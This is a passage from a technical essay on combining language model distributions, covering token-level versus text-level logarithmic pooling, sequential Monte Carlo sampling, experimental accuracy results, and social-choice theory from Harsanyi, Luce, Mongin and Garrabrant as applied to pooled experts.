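The text-level product is not always the better choice either. In the example, both models give the first token "a" a probability of 0.5, yet the pool gives it 0.375. If ten tokens followed "a", with the same disagreement at each, Z would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and the probability of "a" would fall to about 0.6%. This makes sense if the goal is to write a text that is plausible under both models, but less sense if the first token answers a question, such as whether it will rain, and the rest only describes the rain.

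Unlike a text-level product, a token-level product also depends on how finely the engineer divides the text. If "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" were single tokens, the token-level product would give texts that begin with "a" a probability of 0.375 instead of 0.5, even though each model would still assign every text the same probability as before.

### Temperatures and forbidden texts

The same gap appears with a single model when the temperature changes. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. Applying it to each of model 1's next-token distributions leaves the probability that the first token is "a" at 0.5. Applying it to model 1's probabilities of whole texts raises that probability to 0.62, because squaring favors "aa", the model's most probable text. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that the token-level version takes little compute but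 is generally a poor approximation to the text-level one, which is intractable to sample from exactly. Similarly, *When are likely answers right?* (2026) points out that sampling methods that adjust each next-token distribution do not generally produce the most probable texts.

Pooling token by token and pooling over whole texts can give sharply different results when the output is constrained. A rule that forbids some texts acts as an expert in a product that gives those texts zero probability. Suppose the rule forbids "aa". Conditioning model 1's text distribution on this rule gives "ab" a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. If the programmer instead blocks forbidden tokens one at a time, the model still starts with "a" half the time and must then write "b", so "ab" has a probability of 0.5.

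In *Syntactic and semantic control of large language models via sequential monte carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with such constraints at the text level. With their method, small open models outperformed models more than eight times larger. Loula and colleagues attribute the gains to approximating the text-level distribution more closely.

### The physicist and author test

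Chan and colleagues extended this approach to several language models. They first tested whether it matters in practice if pooling is done token by token or over whole texts. They gave the small model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product of the two resulting distributions should favor people who are both physicists and authors.

They generated 200 completions with a beam search that ranked partial texts by the token-level product, then scored the finished completions in two ways. The token-level score multiplied and rescaled the next-token probabilities at every step. The text-level score multiplied the whole completion's probabilities under the two prompts and rescaled once, over the 200 completions. The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because it favors generic first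 words, such as "a" or "my", that suit both prompts.

For comparison, they scored the same completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The text-level scores correlated with this prompt's scores at 0.958, and the token-level scores at 0.090, which was not statistically significant.

The difference is very large, but it comes from one pair of prompts on a model from 2019. The search also selected the 200 completions by their token-level scores, so the test measures only how well each product ranks texts that the token-level product had already found. It doesn't address the separate problem of sampling good texts from the text-level product.

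### Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Chan and colleagues solve that problem approximately with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many partial texts, called particles, in parallel. Each particle carries a weight, which the method corrects as the text grows. For the logarithmic pool, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with M empty particles, each with weight 1.
2. For each unfinished particle, multiply the models' next-token probabilities, each raised to its pooling weight, and draw a token in proportion to the results.
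3. Multiply the particle's weight by the sum of those results before rescaling.
4. If a few particles hold too much of the total weight, draw M new particles from the old ones in proportion to weight, and give them all equal weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every particle has ended. The estimated probability of a text is its share of the total weight.

Step 2 is ordinary token-level pooling, and step 3 corrects it. In the example with two models and two tokens, about half the particles start with "a" and the rest with "b". At the second token, the results add up to 0.6 for particles that start with "a" and to 1 for those that start with "b". The particles that start with "a" therefore end with 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 0.375 of the total weight, which matches the text-level pool.

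The algorithm decides when to redraw by computing the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With ten particles, five of weight 0.6 and five of weight 1, the effective sample size is 64/6.8, or about 9.4. Chan and colleagues redraw when it falls below 90% of M, which is 9 here, so the algorithm would continue with the same particles.

As M grows, the estimate approaches the true text-level pool. With M = 1, the method reduces to token-level pooling, since a single particle always has all the weight. For a linear pool, the corresponding calculation averages the models' probabilities for the text so far, which automatically weights each model by its responsibility. The sum in step 3 is then always 1, so no correction is needed.

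Models with different tokenizers split text into different tokens, so their next-token distributions can't be pooled directly. For such pairs, the algorithm runs over bytes instead. Each model's probability for a byte string is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that spell it, and the implementation approximates this sum.

### Accuracy with two prompts

Chan and colleagues used the instruction-tuned models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). They combined either one model under two prompts or two models under the same prompt, normally with equal weights and ten particles. The tasks were writing SQL database queries, producing data in a required JSON format, sorting words alphabetically, solving school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU). They measured expected accuracy, the share of the total weight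 on correct answers, or equivalently the chance that a text drawn from the pool is correct.

An earlier version of the paper covers three of these tasks and gives the following percent accuracies for one model under two prompts. The minimum and maximum rules are the extremes of the generalized means.

| Task | Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Minimum | Product | Mixture | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
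| JSON | Qwen | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| JSON | Phi | 83.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| JSON | Llama | 86.3 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| Sorting | Qwen | 13.9 | 5.8 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Sorting | Phi | 27.7 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 |
| Sorting | Llama | 38.6 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 40.9 | 37.4 | 34.7 |
| SQL | Qwen | 40.0 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
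| SQL | Phi | 24.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| SQL | Llama | 38.4 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 37.9 |

The product beat the mixture in all nine rows. It beat the better single prompt in six, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in four of those. On SQL, Qwen and Phi did much better with prompt 2 than with prompt 1, and using prompt 2 alone was best. Qwen also had a wide gap between prompts on sorting, but there the product beat the better prompt. The later version, which changes the SQL prompts and adds GSM8K and MMLU, reports consistent gains over the better prompt or model on every task except MMLU.

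Adding particles improved the product and the minimum rule at first but made little difference beyond ten. Most of the benefit came from the weights, because accuracy barely changed when the algorithm never redrew its particles. The algorithm is slow. On the JSON task, Llama alone took 0.76 seconds per example, token-level pooling took 2.34, and ten particles took 15.24. The experiments did not include reasoning models, larger frontier models or open-ended writing.

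### Why the mixture cannot win on this measure

The mixture's accuracy in the table is always within one point of the average of the two prompts' accuracies. Chan and colleagues explain this with a proof. A text-level linear pool gives every event the weighted average of the models' probabilities for it, and "the answer is correct" is an event. The mixture's expected accuracy is therefore the weighted average of the models' accuracies, which can't exceed the best model's accuracy.

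A product can do better when the models agree on the right answer and disagree on the wrong ones. In the running example with outcomes A, B and C, if B is correct, each expert and the linear pool have an expected accuracy of 0.30, while the logarithmic pool has 0.38. If A is correct, the linear pool has 0.35 and the logarithmic pool has 0.31. Consistent with this, the product helped most on questions where both prompts did moderately well.

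The proof covers only systems that draw a random answer. A system that always gives the most probable answer can gain from averaging. Suppose two models give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 on one yes-or-no question, and 0.4 and 0.9 on another. Each model alone would pick the correct answer on only one question, but a system that averages them gives it a probability of 0.65 on both and picks it both times.

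The proof also does not apply to token-level averaging with fixed weights, which is not a mixture of the models' texts. Chan and colleagues use the proof to explain why two earlier token-level averaging methods, UniTE and GaC, mostly fell below the average accuracy of the models they combined. But the accuracy of token-level averaging can be above or below that average. In the first example, it is 0.25 whether the correct answer is "aa" or "ab", while the models average 0.5 if the answer is "aa" and zero if it is "ab". The models in the comparison also differed widely in accuracy, a setting in which UniTE and GaC were already known to be weak.

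### Accuracy and coherence

These results are evidence that, for tasks with one verifiable answer, a product over texts is a better target than a mixture over texts. They provide much less evidence about coherence, because expected accuracy depends on the probability of one event per question, whereas coherence concerns how the probabilities of many events fit together. A single model is coherent even when it is inaccurate. The minimum rule had the best results overall, although it has neither the marginalization property nor external Bayesianity.

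Token-level pooling is coherent on its own, because its next-token probabilities multiply to give a single distribution over texts. A conflict arises if a system uses both levels, for example by writing texts with the token-level product and then ranking them with the text-level product. In the two-token example, such a system starts half of its texts with "a", but its ranking gives those texts a total probability of 0.375. To detect the conflict, an engineer would have to compute the probability of a first token both from the next-token distribution and by adding up the scores of all texts that begin with that token.

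## Whether the combined system has coherent preferences

A system that acts needs coherent choices as well as coherent probabilities. The pooling rules apply to choices too if we read each expert's distribution as the probabilities with which it chooses each option. Each expert is then a policy, and pooling these policies gives the combined system's policy.

### Adding utilities by multiplying policies

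Suppose expert i gives option a the utility uᵢ(a) and chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ(a)). The weighted product of n such policies is

P(a) = c · exp(w₁u₁(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a))

which is the policy of a single agent whose utility is the weighted sum of the experts' utilities. Any policy that gives every option a positive probability has this form on a fixed list of options, because we can take the log-probability of an option as its utility.

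The probabilities fix each expert's utilities, including their scale, up to an added constant. If we double all of expert 1's utilities in the example with A, B and C, its ranking stays the same but its choices become less random, with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The equally weighted product then gives A 0.44 and B 0.38, so A overtakes B, the compromise. An expert can therefore gain influence by choosing less randomly, even if it cares no more about the result.

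Language models trained with rewards often have policies of this kind. Training typically maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model μ. If the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is proportional to μ(a)exp(ηR(a)), where R is the reward and η sets its strength. A weighted product of such policies, with weights that sum to one, has the same form, with the weighted sum of the rewards in place of R. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses this property by training one policy per reward and then adding their weighted logits, so an engineer can change the weights without retraining.

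Whether the method works depends on the penalty. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best policy gives every option some probability. For penalties that allow zero probabilities, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves that no way of merging the policies works for all rewards. The merged policy's weighted reward can fall short of another policy's by any amount. This is because a policy can give an option probability zero whether the option's reward is slightly too low or far too low, so the rewards can't be recovered from the policies.

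Tasks with several steps need a further correction. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) shows that the value of an action under the summed rewards is the weighted sum of its values under the separate rewards, minus a term that grows as the policies disagree more at later steps. In the earlier example with two-token texts, this term is −log Z, and subtracting it turns the token-level pool into the text-level pool. So if the utilities belong to whole texts, only the text-level product, of the two products, adds them correctly.

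### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and has three premises:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
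- The group respects unanimity, a condition that economists call the Pareto principle.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms. Completeness requires that any two lotteries be comparable. Transitivity requires that whenever lottery X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, X also ranks at least as high as Z. Independence requires that the ranking of two lotteries stay the same when the same chance of a third is added to both. Continuity rules out outcomes so good that any chance of them, however small, is worth taking, and outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept. An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

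The theorem's conclusion is that the group's utility function has the form

U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains how the signs of the weights depend on the version of the Pareto principle. If the group only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, some weights may be negative. If it must also consider one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, the weights are non-negative. If it must also strictly prefer a lottery whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive. The weights are unique up to a common factor if, for each member, there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference.

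Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the sum with two people and some fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Give the outcome in which both receive a coconut a group utility of zero, and compare two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. In one, either both people get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, exactly one of them gets the fruit they like and the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so each is indifferent, and by the Pareto principle the group is too. Expected utility then gives

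½U(apple, strawberry) = ½U(apple, coconut) + ½U(coconut, strawberry)

and doubling both sides shows that the utilities add. When Bob gets a coconut either way, only Ann's interests are at stake, so that term must be proportional to Ann's utility, measured from the coconut. The same holds for Bob.

The conclusion still holds approximately when the Pareto conditions are nearly met. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group violates them by at most a certain amount, its utility function lies within half that amount of a weighted sum.

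A weighted product of policies has the utility function that Harsanyi's theorem requires. But it samples its choices, so it sometimes takes an option with lower utility, which an expected-utility maximizer would never do. The theorem does not fix the overall scale of the weights, and multiplying them all by a larger number makes such choices rarer, as lowering the temperature would.

### Removing an option

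A mixture of policies with fixed weights generally has no such utility function that holds across different lists of options, although we can always construct one for any single list.

If option C becomes unavailable, each expert keeps its utilities for A and B, so its new policy is the old one with C removed and the other probabilities rescaled. This is the same calculation as conditioning on "not C", so the numbers from the earlier sections still apply.

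| Pool | A and B with C available | A and B without C | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.35 and 0.30 | 0.458 and 0.542 | 1.17, then 0.85 |
| Logarithmic | 0.31 and 0.38 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.82 both times |

The linear pool makes A more likely than B when C is available, but B more likely than A when C is removed. No single utility function can produce both results through a softmax policy, because the odds of A against B would be exp(u(A) − u(B)) regardless of the other options. The logarithmic pool keeps these odds unchanged when C is removed, for the same reason that it is externally Bayesian.

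The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this stability as a principle of rational choice in the 1950s. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state Luce's Choice Axiom as

P(a from S) = P(a from T) · P(a choice in T from S)

for any smaller list T that lies within S and contains a. Luce proved that a policy that satisfies the axiom, and gives both options in every pair a positive probability, must choose in proportion to exp(utility) for some utility function. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the result to policies that never choose some options. Such a policy satisfies the axiom exactly when the options it might choose are the best ones by some fixed ranking, and removing options only rescales the probabilities of those that remain.

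But violating Luce's axiom need not be a mistake. Suppose half of a city's commuters prefer a taxi to any bus, and the rest prefer buses and divide evenly between red and blue ones. A commuter drawn at random takes the taxi with probability 0.5 and the blue bus with probability 0.25. If the red buses stop running, both probabilities become 0.5. The odds of the taxi against the blue bus fall from 2:1 to 1:1, although no commuter's preferences have changed.

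Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, show that mixtures of softmax policies pass a betting test. Each ticket pays 1 if a chooser picks a certain option from a certain list, and its price is the mixture's probability of making that choice. If one collection of tickets pays no more than another for every chooser with consistent deterministic choices, it must also cost no more. Yang and Brandenburger prove that the rules that pass this test are exactly the probabilistic mixtures of such choosers. Each softmax policy is a mixture of this kind, so a mixture of softmax policies is too.

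A mixture is coherent as a description of an agent drawn at random from a group, but it is less satisfactory as the policy of one agent. With a weight of 0.51 on expert 1, A is the most probable option when A, B and C are all available, but B is the most probable once C is removed. A system that always takes the most probable option would switch from A to B because an option it had not chosen was removed.

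A programmer can preserve the odds by leaving C on the list and redrawing both the expert and the option whenever the result is C. This gives A a probability of 0.538 and is equivalent to weighting the experts by their responsibilities. Redrawing favors expert 1 because it seldom chooses C, but the loss of an option is not evidence that expert 1 has better judgment. The case for using responsibilities is therefore weaker here than it was for beliefs.

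### A cycle from two consistent experts

Top-one routing can produce worse inconsistencies. Suppose expert 1 ranks three options a, b, c from best to worst, and expert 2 ranks them c, a, b. The router sends the choice between a and b, and the choice between b and c, to expert 1. It sends the choice between a and c to expert 2. The system then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, so its preferences form a cycle even though each expert's preferences are transitive.

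A trader can exploit this if the system will pay a cent to exchange its option for one it prefers. Starting with a, the system pays a cent to exchange a for c, another to exchange c for b, and a third to exchange b for a. It now has the option it started with and three cents less, which both experts agree is worse. The trader can repeat this sequence, which philosophers call a money pump, until the system runs out of money.

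Comparing nested lists of options would not reveal the problem if the system only faced pairs, because no pair contains another. Yang and Brandenburger give a cycle like this one as an example that satisfies their strictest consistency condition on pairs alone. The cycle becomes inconsistent once the system must also choose among all three options. Choosing a would conflict with its choice of c over a, and choosing b or c would conflict with its choice from another pair in the same way.

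The betting test also detects the cycle once the full list is included. Suppose one ticket pays if a beats b, another if b beats c, and a third if c beats a. At most two can pay under any single ranking, but the system prices each at 1, or 3 in total. Under a mixture with fixed weights, the three prices never total more than 2, but a milder cycle is still possible. If three equally weighted experts have the rankings (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), the mixture gives probability 2/3 to each of a over b, b over c and c over a. A weighted product cannot produce such a cycle, because it orders all the options by one utility function.

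One can reply that different inputs may be different situations. Someone might reasonably take a slice of cake when the alternative is fruit, but leave it when the alternative is a smaller slice, because taking the smaller one would look more polite. If we describe the outcome as "taking the larger slice when a smaller one was available", the apparent inconsistency disappears. A router might likewise have learned that one expert is more reliable on a certain comparison.

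The problem with this reply is that we could describe every option in terms of its alternatives, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. Two situations should count as different options only if the difference matters to someone. In the example, each expert has one fixed ranking, so neither thinks that the alternatives change an option's value. The trader's cycle also takes place within one sequence of trades, and the system could have kept the same expert throughout.

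### When beliefs and utilities both differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. Experts usually disagree about probabilities as well as utilities, so the system needs a way to combine both.

If the experts share one utility function, linear pooling of their beliefs respects unanimity, because an option's expected utility under the pool is the weighted average of its expected utilities under the experts. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin which implies that only linear pools always respect unanimity. The logarithmic pool fails to do so in the running example. Both experts give B probability 0.30, so both would decline a ticket that costs 0.34 and pays 1 if B happens. The logarithmic pool gives B probability 0.38, so a system that used it would buy the ticket.

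The difficulty is more serious when the experts' utilities also differ. Suppose expert 1 assigns event E probability 0.9 and expert 2 assigns it 0.1. A bet has the following payoffs, measured in each expert's own utility.

| | If E happens | If E does not happen | Expected by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Expert 2 | −3 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
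| Sum of utilities | −2 | −2 | |

Declining gives each expert zero, so both accept the bet. But their utilities sum to −2 whatever happens, so a system that pools their beliefs and adds their utilities refuses it. Reweighting the utilities does not change this while the pooled probability of E is 0.5, because the bet's expected utility is −1 for any weights that sum to one.

If each expert builds a policy from its own expected utility, the equally weighted product of those policies accepts the bet with probability exp(0.6)/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 0.65. If the engineer instead pools the beliefs and averages the utilities before building a single policy, that policy accepts with probability 0.27. The product preserves the experts' shared preference for accepting, while the single policy is based on one set of beliefs and utilities.

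Elkin and Pettigrew describe a related problem, which is that the group's choice can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. If "accepting the bet" counts as one outcome, both experts give it 0.6, and the group accepts. If we split that outcome according to whether E happens, the group refuses. They cite Hild (2001), who constructed cases in which the group's preference reverses repeatedly as the description becomes finer. Including everything any member cares about would solve the problem in principle, but Elkin and Pettigrew consider this infeasible, since even the size of the raindrops can affect how much someone enjoys a walk.

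### Mongin's impossibility result

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, shows that no choice of weights avoids the conflict. In Mongin's example, an insurer asks a panel of experts which new insurance product to sell, and wants to maximize expected utility and follow the panel whenever it is unanimous. If there are two experts whose beliefs differ, and whose utility functions are not rescaled or reversed versions of each other, the insurer has to adopt both the beliefs and the utilities of one expert. If the insurer must also side with an expert who has a strict preference whenever the other is indifferent, even this dictatorship fails, so no solution exists.

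The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies because each expert's overall evaluation of a gamble behaves like a utility. The system's evaluation is therefore a weighted sum of the experts' evaluations, with non-negative weights a₁ and a₂. Choose one outcome as a baseline with utility zero for everyone. Now consider a gamble that gives outcome r in state s and the baseline in every other state. If the system has beliefs p and utilities u, then

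p(s)u(r) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(r) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(r)

If r is certain, the states do not matter, and u(r) = a₁u₁(r) + a₂u₂(r). Substituting this for u(r) above gives

a₁[p(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(r) + a₂[p(s) − p₂(s)]u₂(r) = 0

for every state and outcome. Since neither utility function is a multiple of the other, both coefficients must be zero. A positive a₁ therefore requires p = p₁, and a positive a₂ requires p = p₂. The experts' beliefs differ, so only one weight can be positive, and that expert determines both p and u.

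With three or more experts, Mongin needs stronger assumptions about how much their beliefs or utilities differ, and without them some compromises exist.

The theorem also explains how the product of finished policies could respect the experts' agreement without a dictator. In each state, the product values the bet by adding a₁p₁(s)u₁(r) and a₂p₂(s)u₂(r), so it applies each expert's beliefs to that expert's own gains. We can write this as a sum of utilities that depend on the state, and Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if such utilities are allowed. But the system then has no definite beliefs of its own, because any change in its probabilities can be offset by a change in its utilities. In Mongin's view, this removes the paradox but also abandons Bayesianism. Stricter theories, which let utilities vary with the state but still fix the probabilities, bring back a weaker form of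 the conflict.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Perhaps the system should not follow the experts when they agree only by coincidence. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) defends this view with the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbor. Some of the poorer country's inhabitants expect the bridge to end the old way of life, and welcome that. The others would hate to lose the old way of life, but expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but their reasons contradict one another, so Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organization no reason to fund it.

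The bet has the same structure. Expert 1 accepts because it gains if E occurs and assigns E a high probability, while expert 2 accepts because it loses if E occurs and assigns E a low probability. If they agreed on the probability of E, at least one would refuse, since each accepts only if the outcome that favors it has a probability above 0.75.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make this restriction precise by requiring the group to respect unanimous indifference only between options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. The group's beliefs must then be a linear combination of its members' beliefs, with coefficients that sum to one, and its utility function must be a linear combination of the members' utility functions. Further conditions make the coefficients non-negative, which gives a linear pool and a weighted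 sum of utilities. The result assumes that events can be divided as finely as one likes, so it does not apply directly to a classifier with a few labels.

The first step of Gilboa and colleagues' proof shows why a condition about shared beliefs constrains the pool. Suppose every member gives an event probability one half. Every member is then indifferent to swapping the prize for the event happening with the prize for it not happening, so the group must be indifferent too. If the group prefers one prize to the other, it must also give the event probability one half. They then extend this agreement from one event to all events and obtain the linear combination.

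Mongin doubts that a group should be bound by its members' beliefs, even when they are unanimous. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, and so gives probability 0.1 to the number of white balls drawn being even. An observer who knows the setup can infer from these probabilities that both drew white, so the number is certainly even, but a linear pool still gives this probability 0.1.

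A logarithmic pool of the same two numbers also gives 0.1. It does better if the two people report probabilities for all four combinations of colors. Each person gives probability zero to the combinations in which their own ball is black, so only "both white" has a nonzero probability in the pool. The pool then gives the event probability one, as in the cases that Baccelli and Stewart studied.

Combining beliefs and utilities separately requires access to both. The insurer who sees only the experts' rankings cannot do it, and neither can an engineer who has only finished policies. Mongin still prefers this solution, arguing that people may have the final say on what they value but not on facts. Mongin also admits that values and beliefs are hard to separate. For example, people consider a hole in the ozone layer bad only because of what they believe about its effects.

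### Giving up the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of rational agency, rejects a different premise. In his proposal, called geometric rationality, a group ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric average of its members' expected utilities, with each member's utility scaled from 0 to 1. This multiplies the members' expected utilities, whereas multiplying policies multiplies the exponentials of utilities and so adds the utilities.

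The resulting preferences violate independence. In Garrabrant's example of a married couple, Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like best. If he gets the offer, they will move there. The utilities below are illustrative.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
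| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the alternative, because Bob already does well on average and the alternative should therefore favor Alice. This reversal violates independence, since the same chance of California has been added to both options. The couple would also rather toss a coin between the two cities than choose either outright, because the coin gives Alice 0.40 and Bob 0.35, with a product of 0.14. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes.

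The usual defense of the axioms is that anyone who violates them is open to exploitation. *On The Independence Axiom* sets out this argument, but calls the three axioms other than independence relatively uncontroversial. In the couple's case, the exploiter would wait until the job falls through and then offer to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a small fee. Garrabrant answers that the couple would decline, because they evaluate the whole plan, including the possibility that Bob would have gone to California, and keep to it after learning that he will not. This avoids the loss, but it makes their choice between the two cities depend on something that didn't happen.

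Some critics reply that the couple can keep independence if we treat "Atlanta after a fair chance of California" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta" and give it a higher utility. This reply has the same drawback as it did for the preference cycle, although here the couple really do care about the difference. Others object that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than Garrabrant's plan. Garrabrant assumes that efficient compensation is impossible for so large a decision.

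Another difficulty is that the geometric average depends on where each utility scale has its zero. If we add 1 to all of Bob's utilities and halve the results, his preferences do not change, but Atlanta now has a product of 0.33 and Boston 0.16, so the couple move to Atlanta. Harsanyi's sum also needs weights that make different people's scales comparable, but adding a constant to one person's utilities never changes how the sum ranks the options.

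Geometric rationality also does not solve the problem of experts agreeing for opposite reasons. We can extend it to the bet on E by letting each expert use its own beliefs and rescaling the utilities so that −3 becomes 0, 0 becomes 0.75 and 1 stays at 1. Each expert then has an expected utility of 0.9 from accepting and 0.75 from declining, so the group accepts a bet that one of the two experts is bound to lose.

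## Whether each expert gains from being pooled

A pooled system can have coherent preferences and still serve some of its experts badly. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) work out when every expert is better off in the pool than alone. They model a neural network as a group of agents, each represented by a probability distribution over outcomes, and combine these distributions by logarithmic pooling.

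### Welfare and gain

Lee and colleagues define an expert's welfare under outcome y as log Pᵢ(y), the log of the probability that the expert itself gave to y. Its gain is its expected welfare when outcomes follow the pool P, minus its expected welfare when they follow its own distribution:

Δᵢ = the sum of [P(y) − Pᵢ(y)] log Pᵢ(y) over all outcomes y

Every expert gives every outcome a positive probability, so the logarithms are finite.

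One reason for this definition is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents predict the outcomes they favor and then act to make those predictions come true. An agent that likes cats, for example, assigns a high probability to seeing itself pet one. The other reason is that language models learn by maximizing the log probability of their training text. The weighted sum of these utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, again gives the logarithmic pool.

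In the example with outcomes A, B and C, expert 1's expected welfare is −0.90 under its own distribution, −1.33 under the equally weighted logarithmic pool and −1.35 under the linear pool. Expert 2's figures are the same, so both experts lose under either pool. This is consistent with the earlier result that the logarithmic pool's log probability is never below the experts' average, because that result concerns the log of the pool's probabilities. Here each expert scores the outcomes with its own probabilities, and the pool only determines how often each outcome occurs.

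### Why linear pools always leave someone worse off

In a linear pool, P(y) − Pᵢ(y) is the weighted average of the differences Pⱼ(y) − Pᵢ(y). The weighted sum of the gains is therefore

w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ = the sum of wᵢwⱼ[Pⱼ(y) − Pᵢ(y)] log Pᵢ(y) over all i, j and y

Each pair of experts appears in this sum twice, once in each order. Adding the two terms gives

wᵢwⱼ[Pⱼ(y) − Pᵢ(y)][log Pᵢ(y) − log Pⱼ(y)]

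and summing this over all outcomes gives −wᵢwⱼ[KL(Pᵢ || Pⱼ) + KL(Pⱼ || Pᵢ)]. So

w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ = −(the sum of wᵢwⱼKL(Pᵢ || Pⱼ) over all i and j)

The right side is negative if every weight is positive and the experts don't all agree, so at least one expert must lose. In the running example, the divergence is 0.896 in each direction, so the weighted sum is −2 × 0.25 × 0.896 = −0.448, and each expert loses 0.448. Lee and colleagues prove the theorem differently, using the fact that the entropy of an average of different distributions is higher than the average of their entropies. They explain the theorem by random dictatorship, where the lottery may select an expert with very different preferences.

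The theorem fails unless every weight is positive, a condition that appears in the paper's appendix but not in the main text's version of the theorem. Suppose a dictator gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another expert gives it 0.6. The pool is the dictator's distribution, so the dictator gains nothing and the other expert gains 0.12. This is consistent with the formula because the other expert's gain has zero weight in the sum. Under top-one routing, therefore, the selected expert never gains from being pooled, though the experts that the router ignores can.

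### Two outcomes

With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool can't benefit everyone either. Let xᵢ be expert i's probability of rain and x the pool's. The gain simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)]

The logarithm is positive if the expert considers rain more likely than not. An expert gains only if the pool is more extreme than the expert, giving rain a higher probability if the expert considers it likely and a lower one if the expert considers it unlikely.

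The pool's log-odds are a weighted average of the experts' log-odds, so if the experts disagree and all have positive weight, x lies strictly between the lowest and highest xᵢ. Pooling raises the probability of the lowest expert, who avoids a loss only if their original probability was at least 0.5. It lowers the probability of the highest expert, who avoids a loss only if their original probability was at most 0.5. These conditions can't both hold, because the lowest probability is below the highest, so at least one of the two experts loses.

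For example, if two experts give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their equally weighted logarithmic pool is 0.79. The less confident expert gains 0.08 and the more confident one loses 0.25.

### A case where both experts gain

With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose two equally weighted experts share a favorite outcome but disagree sharply about the other two.

| Distribution | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Expected welfare of each expert |
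|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | −0.618 when alone |
| Expert 2 | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0.299 | −0.618 when alone |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | −0.531 |
| Linear pool | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | −1.467 |

Each expert gives almost no probability to the other's second choice, so the logarithmic pool moves most of the probability of both second choices to the shared favorite. Both experts gain about 0.087. Under the linear pool, each expert's least favorite outcome happens 15% of the time, and both lose 0.849.

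This works only if the disagreement is extreme. If each expert assigned 0.01 instead of 0.001 to its least likely outcome, and 0.29 to its second most likely, both would lose 0.044 under the logarithmic pool. With 0.05 and 0.25, both would lose 0.055.

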